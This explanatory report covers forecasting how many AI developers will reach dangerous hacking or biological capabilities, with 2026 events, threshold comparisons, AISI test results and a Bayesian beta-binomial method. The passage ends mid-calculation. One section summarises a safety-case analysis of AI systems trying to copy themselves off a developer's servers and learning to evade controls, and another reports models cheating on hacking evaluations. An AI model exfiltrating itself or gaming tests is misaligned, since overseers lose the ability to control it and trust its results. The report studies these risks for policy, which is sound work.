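# Forecasting how many AI developers will reach a dangerous capability

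## What is forecast and why the number matters

Some abilities that AI systems can learn could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments and companies would like to know in advance how widely such an ability will spread. One way to measure this is to count how many of the organisations that train AI models will have a system with a stated ability by a stated date. A useful forecast gives a probability for each possible number. A standard way to get those probabilities is Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster expresses a belief as probabilities and revises them as outcomes come in.

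The question became practical in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an unpublished post in which the company described the model as far ahead of any other in this respect. Anthropic held it back from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to give defenders time, and that OpenAI was already preparing a model that might match it.

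The time defenders had depended on how soon other companies matched Mythos. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expected similar systems from other companies "in a few months", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a range of 6 to 12 months for "many other AI companies". Neither forecast specified how many companies. It is also unclear what counts as a match. By the autumn, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to Mythos in one of Anthropic's tests but trailed newer American systems, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported. A count of developers that had caught up with Mythos could therefore have differed from a count of those level with the front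 runner on the same day.

### Dates, counts and computing power

Most published forecasts in this area are probably about dates. The forecaster picks a threshold, which is a stated level of ability and a test for whether a system has reached it, and estimates when the first crossing will happen, meaning when some developer's system first reaches the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of this kind. It covers expert surveys, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and projections from the growth of computing power. These forecasts estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which the report defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Markets and computing-power projections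 put the central estimate in the 2030s, and the latest large survey gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone. Forecasts of how many developers will have crossed a threshold by a given date seem much harder to find, though the report cannot prove that they are rare, because it was meant to review arrival forecasts.

The date when the first developer crosses the capability threshold leaves almost entirely open how many others will follow. Suppose one company crosses in March. By December, eight rivals might have followed, or none. A forecast of March would be right in both cases, but a hospital deciding how quickly to replace its old software would want to know which to expect. It needs a forecast of how many developers will cross within a set period, called the window.

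Other research forecasts how many models will exceed a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the limit in the European Union's AI Act by the end of 2028. Compute appeals to forecasters because it follows from spending, which they can project. But it is a rougher guide to what a model can do, and a company that trains six such models adds six to the total. A forecast like this therefore doesn't give the number of developers whose models have a given hacking ability.

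### The ideas behind a Bayesian count

For this count, a capability is dangerous if a system could do serious harm with it, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. Similarly, a locksmith who can open every front door in a street has a dangerous capability even if nothing is ever stolen. The forecast is of how many developers reach such a capability, which is a separate question from how often it is used to do harm.

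An example with seeds helps explain the statistical terms. A gardener sows an unfamiliar variety in fifteen pots and gives each pot two weeks to sprout. Ten pots have had their full two weeks, and three of them sprouted. She sowed the other five later, and none has sprouted yet. How many of those five will sprout within their two weeks?

The answer depends on the share of pots that would sprout if she kept sowing this variety forever, which she cannot observe. For developers, the corresponding quantity is the crossing rate, the unknown long-run share of developers that cross, which statisticians write as the Greek letter theta (θ). Her prior is how she spread probability over all the possible shares before she looked at any pot. If other packets from the same firm mostly did well, she put much of that probability on high shares. Three sprouts in ten pots is fewer than she expected, so she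 moves probability towards lower shares, and the revised spread is her posterior. She does not move all of it to 30%, because ten pots are a small sample and her experience with the other packets still counts.

However, she wanted to know how many of her five pots would sprout. The predictive distribution gives a probability for each number of sprouts from zero to five, and these six probabilities add up to 100%. It includes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which would remain even if she knew the share exactly. With a share of 30%, all five pots would still stay bare about 17% of the time. The second is that she doesn't know the share, so she calculates the probabilities for every share the posterior allows and averages them, giving likelier shares more weight. The result is more spread out than if she were sure the share was 30%, so a forecaster who ignores uncertainty about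 the share will be too confident.

This works only if the ten pots are a fair guide to the other five. The usual condition is that the pots are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change any of her probabilities. This is a claim about what she knows, so the pots can still differ in some respects. If she remembers that three of the late pots stand next to a radiator, swapping labels would change her probabilities and the condition fails. She also doesn't treat exchangeable pots as independent. A sprout in the eleventh pot makes her more hopeful about the twelfth, because it suggests that the whole packet is better than she thought.

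In an invented example, ten AI developers have known outcomes, and three of them crossed the threshold. Five more are pending, meaning that nobody yet knows their outcomes. The arithmetic is the same as for the seeds, but the assumptions are harder to defend. There is no endless supply of AI developers for theta to be a share of, so the crossing rate is better understood as a way to express how much we can learn about one company from another's result. A forecaster also usually knows a good deal about how the companies differ, such as that one has ten times the chips of another, or hired half of its staff from a third. Much of the disagreement over such a forecast will be about whether the developers with known outcomes are similar enough to the pending ones.

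### What depends on the number

If only one company has a capability, it controls who can use it, but once ten companies do, access depends on the least careful of them. In 2026, the American government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, pointed out that restricting one company may achieve less as similar capabilities appear elsewhere. The number also matters to regulators. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its rules will cover may hire too few people to apply them, or may burden more companies than it intended.

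The most general argument for caring about the number concerns the total risk. Suppose that every developer with the capability has the same chance, h, of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that what happens at one developer has no bearing on what happens at another. One developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − h. All N of them avoid it with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

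1 − (1 − h)^N.

If h is 5%, an illustrative figure, the combined chance is 5% for one developer, 14% for three and 40% for ten. Regulators who accept a 0.1% risk from each developer accept a total risk of about 1% from ten, so a limit per developer caps the total only if someone also has a rough estimate of N.

N is usually uncertain, so it is better to apply the formula to each possible number and average the results, weighted by the probabilities in the predictive distribution. Using only the average number can mislead. If five developers are certain to have the capability, the combined risk at 5% each is 23%. If it is equally likely that none or ten will have it, the average is still five, but the risk is 20%. The difference is larger for an agency with enough staff to supervise six developers, which is certain to cope in the first case but has an even chance of being overwhelmed in the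 second.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this formula naive. They consider a single developer that runs a very large number of AI systems, divided into subsystems, and they define catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Their main objection is that the formula doesn't account for how people react. If a system tries and fails to copy itself out of the developer's servers, the developer will probably notice and tighten its controls, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

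Clymer and colleagues work through an extreme policy in which the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. Catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before any is caught. If attempts are independent, the probability of this is the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it either succeeds or is caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of being caught and an 80% chance of failing unnoticed. Under the naive formula, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of catastrophe. Under the withdrawal policy, the chance never rises above 5%, however many attempts there are. They also adjust the risk upward, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls and do better next time.

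Some of this probably carries over from the subsystems of one company to a group of companies.

 

Companies read about one another's accidents and may tighten their controls in response, but a company may also keep a failed attempt to itself. A single developer can switch off everything it runs, but nobody can do that for ten developers in several countries. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk where news of failures spreads quickly and is more accurate where it does not.

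Another objection is that only one developer may be able to cause the disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety while they race for a new technology. In the base case, each company carries its own independent risk, as in the formula above. In the alternative, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so the total risk is the average of the companies' individual risks, weighted by their chances of winning. If each company's risk is 5%, the total is 5% whether there are three companies or thirty. This version fits a danger that comes only from the most advanced system, but it fits hacking poorly because criminals can misuse the fourth company's system as well as the first's.

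Even so, the number of competitors may change how each of them behaves, and so change h. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main version, the companies split a fixed industry-wide hazard, so an extra company working at the same pace adds no danger. The risk still rises because each company races harder. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. When each company instead has a fixed hazard of its own, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five. The percentages rest on inputs from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real risk. But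 the model shows that the assumption that h stays constant as N changes needs justification.

A forecaster has to start with the wording of the question and a record of which developers have already reached the capability, because every later figure depends on both. The next steps are to do the basic calculation for exchangeable developers and then choose a prior, which is easier to judge after seeing how much it changes the answer. The forecaster can then drop the simplifying assumptions one at a time. Developers differ and copy one another, some that have not yet reached the capability will do so later, some are not on any list, and some may reach it without noticing or without telling anyone. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with expert judgement and, when the forecast window has closed, scores it against what happened.

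## Defining the question and recording who has crossed

Before saying whether an AI developer has reached a dangerous capability, a forecaster has to decide what to count, which level of ability is dangerous and who tests for it, which dates matter, and which developers to include. Two careful people who decide these things differently can report different numbers for the same events of 2026.

### What to count

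A forecast could count developers, base models, modified copies of models, or deployed systems, where a system is a model together with the tools and software through which it acts. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that can break into corporate networks, and within a month 2,000 people have retrained copies of it and are running them in 30,000 separate programs. A forecaster counting developers or base models would record one crossing. One counting modified copies could record up to 2,000, and one counting systems up to 30,000. The correct counts would probably be lower, since retraining can damage an ability and many of the programs would give the model no access to a network.

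Closed models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the model's system card describes "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026), so at least two systems use the same model.

The right unit depends on what the forecast is for. A regulator planning how many companies to supervise should count developers. The developer count also suits the formula for total risk in the previous section, except where a developer has published its model's weights and so no longer controls who uses it. A reasonable compromise is to count developers and ask separately whether any that cross will publish their weights. Such a release could come fairly soon after the first crossing. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed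 models that had come out 4 to 7 months earlier.

Counting developers still requires a rule about companies that modify other people's models. A company that retrains an open-weight model already above the threshold has a dangerous system of its own, even though it added nothing to the capability. Someone worried about who controls such systems may want to count it. But dozens of companies could do this in a week, so a forecaster interested in how many can build the capability should count the company only if the original model was below the threshold.

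### Why declarations cannot be added up

Some developers publish frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability, and they announce when a model reaches one. These announcements are attractive as data because developers see their models first, but the companies define their levels differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) documents differences in the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

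OpenAI has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. A model reaches Google DeepMind's level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no hacking threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed the ability as a possible danger without setting a level, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

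In April 2026, OpenAI classified its model GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the main outside test and, in the view of Anterola and colleagues, met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no threshold to declare crossed. A count of that month's declarations would therefore include only one developer, although at least two had the ability. Only two months earlier, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, had described an emerging consensus among its member companies on core hacking thresholds.

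Even when companies word their thresholds similarly, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons all concern substantial help for people with limited skills or resources. Yet Anthropic wrote in April that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its version, CB-1. Its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give significant help of this kind, but it rejected that reading as a poor match for the risk it had in mind. A judge who applied the literal wording would therefore record a crossing, contrary to the company's verdict. Numerical definitions would help, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's earlier thresholds had a precise one,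 and Anthropic had not said how it would measure it.

Companies also differ in how much evidence they want before they declare that a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. By then its experts had watched the model break out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. This is strong evidence of skill, but whether it amounts to "many" critical systems is OpenAI's own judgement. If two developers had identical models, the more cautious one would probably declare first.

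A forecaster who asks whether Google has "crossed its threshold" has to name the level, because Google has more than one kind. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of a Google document, lists the model as having reached Google's alert threshold for hacking but not the critical capability level above it. In an April 2026 update to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) announced another kind, the tracked capability level, in certain domains.

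### Using an outside test

An outside test gives every developer's models the same task. The most useful one for measuring hacking ability is probably "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

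The simulated network has no defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expected scores to keep rising with a larger allowance. Scores can also change without a new product. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. A model can also finish by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The question therefore has to specify the token allowance and who decides whether a completed attempt is genuine.

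### Deriving a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' different wordings into a shared minimum that an outsider could check. They set the existing definitions side by side and sort them by what they measure, such as ability or harm. For hacking, they then translate ability into harm. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and calculate, for each kind,

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

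They first estimate that cybercrime would cost about $500 billion a year in a world without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They base this on another group's estimate and divide it among the ten kinds. For ransomware and network takeovers at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

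They next looked for a test to stand in for the ability. It had to be hard enough that the best models did not already get top marks, be validated by other people, and measure something close to a real attack. The 32-step range met these criteria best, although nobody outside AISI had yet replicated its results. They rejected Cybench, a well-known set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already solved about 93% of it.

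The test score then goes into the formula. Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts, so they give AI-assisted network takeovers a 60% chance of success, and they assume that AI adds attempts equal to 10% of the old total. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can pay to use the model. The last step adjusts this total for access, doubling it if the weights are published and cutting it to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use the model. They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks, though the law uses it for the damage from a single incident.

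The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and two of their results suggest that the calculation cannot yet set a threshold. When they multiply the chances of success at each stage of a network takeover, they get 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they took from the test. In their calculation, a model that never finishes the test also still adds $49.9 billion of harm, because most of the total comes from simple crimes such as phishing. If the $1 billion figure were the threshold, models would cross it long before they could complete the 32 steps.

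Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum on the test alone. A model crosses if it completes the full test at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt, with the software and number of attempts fixed in advance. No model from before 2026 had finished the test, so they see the first completions as a real change and a more defensible threshold than an arbitrary cut-off such as 5%. Higher levels would cover models that find unknown flaws by themselves and models that break into well-protected targets.

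They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the matter. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose has a lower end above zero after just one success, so a lucky attempt can still decide it. A model that finishes only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts.

They propose no threshold for biological weapons, because there is no validated test of the whole process from planning to release and there have been too few real attacks to check an estimate against. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This roughly reconciles OpenAI's wording, a fivefold speed-up for several months, with Anthropic's, which they read as a doubling over a year. Three months at five times the normal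 pace produces a year's worth of extra progress, as does a year at double pace. Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, because Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on an index of general ability in 134 days, about 2.7 times the earlier rate. This threshold makes sense only with the developer as the unit, because it measures how quickly one company's successive models improve.

### Crossings in 2025 and 2026

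The table lists declarations and test results relevant to counting the developers that have crossed the threshold, including two judgments that a model had not crossed it. "Biology" includes chemical weapons where a company's level covers both.

| Date | Developer and model | Level or test | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CB-1, biology | Declared crossed as a precaution | Anterola and colleagues |
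| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | High, biology | Treated as crossed as a precaution | Anterola and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Uplift level 1, biology | Judged not reached | Anterola and colleagues |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, first model at this level | High, hacking | Treated as crossed | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | CB-2, biology | Judged not crossed; CB-1 maintained | Anterola and colleagues |
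| April 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | AISI's 32-step test | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, hacking and biology | Treated as crossed | Anterola and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, newer Mythos Preview | AISI's 32-step test | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI's 32-step test | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
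| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, hacking | "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, hacking | Declared crossed | OpenAI |

At the end of May 2026, two developers had a model that could finish the 32-step hacking test at least once. Only Anthropic had a model that finished it at least half the time, and only Anthropic had completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Counting declarations of a hacking threshold instead would also give one developer, but it would be OpenAI, so a forecaster who took "one developer" from a news report could easily have the wrong company in mind. The count of declarations would rise to two if Google's alert threshold were included. No developer had yet declared the Critical level.

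### How much the Mythos results show

People also disagree about how large a step Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding software flaws from building exploits for them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Their argument had some basis, because several early results came from a weaker checkpoint of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

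The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, so much of the rise could come from people searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

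Models could also rank differently depending on whether a test gives each one the same number of dollars or the same number of tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes tests by XBOW, a security company, in which Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

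Commentators differed on Mythos' abilities. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated them at "50/50". In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model was roughly in line with the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its abilities had still reached a frightening level.

That distinction is useful for a count. A model can cross a threshold without being a surprise, so the skill the threshold covers matters more than the size of the jump. There is good evidence that Anthropic had crossed a threshold for building exploits by April 2026. Some developers may have crossed one for finding flaws earlier. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos.

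### Fixing the dates and the list

The window needs a start, an end and a rule for dating a crossing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It declared that Astra had reached it on 1 September and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. If the window had closed on 31 August, Astra would have counted only under a rule that used the first of these dates. Ideally, a crossing would be dated from when the ability first appeared inside the company, but outsiders rarely know that date. A publication date is later but easier to check.

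Developers that crossed before the forecast's start date can stay in a running total, but a forecast of new crossings should leave them out because they don't show how many others will follow.

The forecaster should write down the list of eligible developers before looking at any outcomes. In the invented example, three of ten developers with known outcomes crossed, or 30%. Suppose the forecaster decides that four of the other seven were never serious contenders and removes them. The share rises to 50%, even though no developer's outcome has changed. A forecaster who wanted a reassuring answer could instead add forty tiny companies that did not cross to the original ten, lowering the share to 6%. Each of these lists might be defensible, but only if the forecaster chose it without regard to the results.

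A written rule for which developers to count is better than a list from memory, because the companies that come to mind are often those that crossed the threshold. The rule also has to suit the threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The other three companies had no threshold to declare crossed, so a forecaster who counted declarations would record them as safe whatever their models could do. Developers that appear after the forecaster has fixed the list need a separate estimate.

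### A question that two judges would settle alike

With these choices made, a question about hacking could read:

> How many developers on the list will have a model that completes all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in at least three of ten attempts, according to results that AISI publishes between 1 January and 31 December 2027?

The following rules belong to the question:

- The list contains every organisation that trained a model for which AISI had published a hacking result by 31 December 2026, except those that had already met the threshold.
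- All ten attempts use the same version of the model and the same software, with at most 100 million tokens each. AISI's published count is final, including its decision on whether an attempt was genuine.
- A developer counts once, however many of its models pass. If it modified another organisation's model, it counts only if AISI had not already found that the original passed.
- A developer for which AISI publishes no qualifying result adds nothing to the count. If AISI publishes no results from this test during 2027, the question is void.

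Requiring three completions reduces the effect of luck. A model that finishes 5% of the time would pass about 1% of such tests, while one that finishes 60% of the time would pass about 99%. AISI probably chooses to test the more capable developers, so the answer would be a poor guide to companies it has never tested. The count will also miss any developer that has the ability but no published result, so it will need a correction later. The void rule may well be needed, because AISI is already building harder ranges with active defenders.

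GPT-5.5 is a good test of the question's wording. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, credit it with 2 completions in 10, while AISI reports 3. Two judges using different sources would disagree about whether it had passed. These rules require both judges to use AISI's figure, so GPT-5.5 passes.

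## Calculating the probability of each possible number

Once the question is worded and the record is complete, a forecaster who treats the developers as exchangeable needs only three counts: the number of developers with known outcomes (n), the number of those that crossed (k), and the number still pending (m). In the invented example, n is 10, k is 3 and m is 5. The forecaster wants a probability for each possible number of crossings among the five pending developers. For now, we assume that the record contains no mistakes and that the forecaster knows nothing about the pending developers except that they belong on the list.

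### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why a forecaster may reason with a long-run rate at which AI developers reach the capability, even though the number of developers is finite. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) dates his proof for yes-or-no outcomes to 1929.

The theorem is about an infinite sequence of outcomes, here 1 for a crossing and 0 for none. The sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite part of it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In that case, as Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, set out, there is exactly one probability distribution over θ, between 0 and 1, that reproduces all the forecaster's probabilities. The probability of any particular list of n outcomes with k crossings is the average, over that distribution, of

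θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k).

This expression is the probability of the list if each developer crosses independently with probability θ. The forecaster's beliefs are therefore the same as if θ were drawn once from a distribution, the prior, and each developer then crossed independently with that probability.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives the example of drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mix of two colours. The calculation treats the mix as if it had been drawn at random, although it is actually fixed. As with the gardener's pots, the developers' real chances may differ, as long as the forecaster has no information about whose are better.

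The theorem lets her express a judgement of symmetry as a prior over θ and update it on the record, but she still has to choose the prior, because every distribution over θ is compatible with exchangeability. The theorem also doesn't show whether the judgement of symmetry was right.

### What changes for a short list

De Finetti's result requires that the list of developers could go on forever, with the forecaster treating each new developer like the others. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a two-outcome example from Persi Diaconis in which the result fails. In a version about developers, two companies are bidding for the only computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Exactly one will cross, and the forecaster has no idea which. Swapping their names doesn't change the forecast, so they are exchangeable. But no prior over the crossing rate θ can describe this belief, because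 it would have to give zero probability both to two crossings and to none. The chance that both cross is the average of θ², which is zero only if θ is certain to be 0, and the chance that neither crosses is the average of (1 − θ)², which is zero only if θ is certain to be 1.

When developers compete for something scarce, one developer's success makes another's less likely. A forecaster who uses de Finetti's theorem rules this out by assuming that developers share an unknown rate of success. Under that assumption, learning that one developer has reached the capability can only raise the others' probabilities or leave them unchanged. The restriction matters less for long lists of developers, because the correlation between exchangeable developers' outcomes can't be very negative in a large group. It can be as low as −1 in a group of two, but no lower than −1/14 in a group of fifteen.

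Diaconis and David Freedman derived a bound on the error in de Finetti's formula when a list is part of a longer exchangeable one. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) presents this bound as a reason to keep using the formula as an approximation. For yes-or-no outcomes, some prior over crossing rates gets the probability of every event right to within twice the length of the short list divided by the length of the long one. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point for fifteen developers, the forecaster would have to see them as part of an exchangeable population of 3,000, which is far more than the number of serious AI developers. However, the bound covers the worst case, and most forecasters' beliefs are probably much closer to the formula than it guarantees.

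Any finite set of exchangeable events can also be described exactly as drawing balls from an urn without replacement, where the mix of balls may be uncertain. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2023) attributes this result to Kendall. For fifteen developers, the forecaster needs a probability for each total number of crossings from 0 to 15. Given the total, every group of that size is equally likely to be the one that crossed. The forecaster needs no crossing rate or imaginary developers, and the method also works for the two bidders, whose total is certain to be one.

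### Deriving the beta-binomial distribution

The usual prior for a crossing rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers. It gives each value of θ a weight of

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1).

A larger a puts more weight on high rates, and a larger b puts more on low ones. The mean is a / (a + b), and the distribution becomes narrower as a and b grow. If both equal 1, the two powers are zero and every rate has the same weight, which statisticians call the uniform prior. To turn the weights into probabilities, the forecaster divides them by the total area under the curve. That area is the beta function, B(a, b). For whole numbers, it equals (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!, where, for example, 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

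Next comes the record. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each θ by the probability of the observed outcomes if θ were the true rate. For k crossings among n developers, that probability is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). The powers add up, giving

θ^(a + k − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + n − k − 1),

and these are the weights of another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). So the update takes two additions: the crossings go on to a, and the developers that did not cross go on to b. This is why people often describe a and b as imaginary earlier observations.

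The posterior describes the rate, but the forecast is about a count. If θ were known, the probability of y crossings among m pending developers would be

C(m, y) × θ^y × (1 − θ)^(m − y),

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the m developers cross. This is the binomial distribution. The forecaster averages it over the posterior. The powers of θ and 1 − θ add up again, the area under the new curve is another beta function, and the result is

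P(y) = C(m, y) × B(a + k + y, b + n − k + m − y) / B(a + k, b + n − k).

This is the beta-binomial distribution. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same formula, with a uniform prior, for the number of times an outcome occurs in a new sample from a subgroup of a population.

A beta prior is convenient, but it restricts how the forecaster can learn from the record. If k of the first n developers have crossed, her probability that the next one will is (a + k) / (a + b + n), where a and b are the prior's parameters. For a given n, each extra crossing therefore raises the probability by the same amount. Gnedin (2026), in *Exchangeable testing against an unknown benchmark*, notes that for yes-or-no outcomes, only a beta prior gives probabilities that are linear in k. A forecaster who would learn much more from the second crossing than from the eighth, perhaps because the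 second would show that the leader's method can be copied, needs a different prior.

### The rule of succession

With one pending developer and a uniform prior, the formula shrinks to

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. In the example it gives 4/12, or one third. This is slightly higher than the observed share of 30% because the uniform prior has a mean of one half.

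Gnedin shows that the rule also follows from counting places in a ranking, without calculus. To apply the argument to the ten developers, we rank them from most to least capable and place the threshold below the three that crossed it and above the seven that did not. The ranking then has eleven items and twelve gaps, counting the two ends. An eleventh developer is equally likely to land in any gap, and four of the twelve are above the threshold.

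The uniform prior treats the twelve gaps as equally likely, which assumes that the threshold is placed like one more developer picked at random. Before looking at the record, we would have to think it as likely to fall at the bottom of the ranking as at the top. People who define dangerous capabilities usually set the threshold higher than a random pick would. Anterola and colleagues, for example, chose a hacking test that no model from before 2026 had finished. For a new threshold, the uniform prior may well give too high a probability of crossing.

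Critics of Laplace's rule have long objected mainly to what it implies when every outcome so far has been the same. If all ten developers had crossed, the next would cross with probability 11/12, but the probability that all five pending developers cross would be only 11/16, and the probability that the next eleven all cross would be 1/2. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1847 considered 100 cases that all agree and 1,000 still to be examined. Under the rule, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases agreeing too, which De Morgan called "at variance with all our notions". The uniform prior gives zero probability to a law that holds without exception over an unlimited number of cases, and in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed reserving some prior probability for such a law.

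The objection does not apply to the invented example, because some developers crossed and others did not, which rules out both "all cross" and "none cross" as laws. It would matter early on, when none of ten developers has crossed and a forecaster needs to know whether the capability is rare or out of everyone's reach.

### The calculation for five pending developers

With a uniform prior, three crossings among ten developers give a posterior of Beta(4, 8). The forecaster could put these numbers into the formula, but working through the pending developers one at a time is just as easy. This is like drawing balls from an urn that starts with four red and eight white. Each draw represents one pending developer, and red means a crossing. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Gnedin and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) both describe this scheme, called the Pólya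 urn. The number of red draws follows the beta-binomial distribution.

For no further crossings, all five draws have to be white:

8/12 × 9/13 × 10/14 × 11/15 × 12/16 = 0.181.

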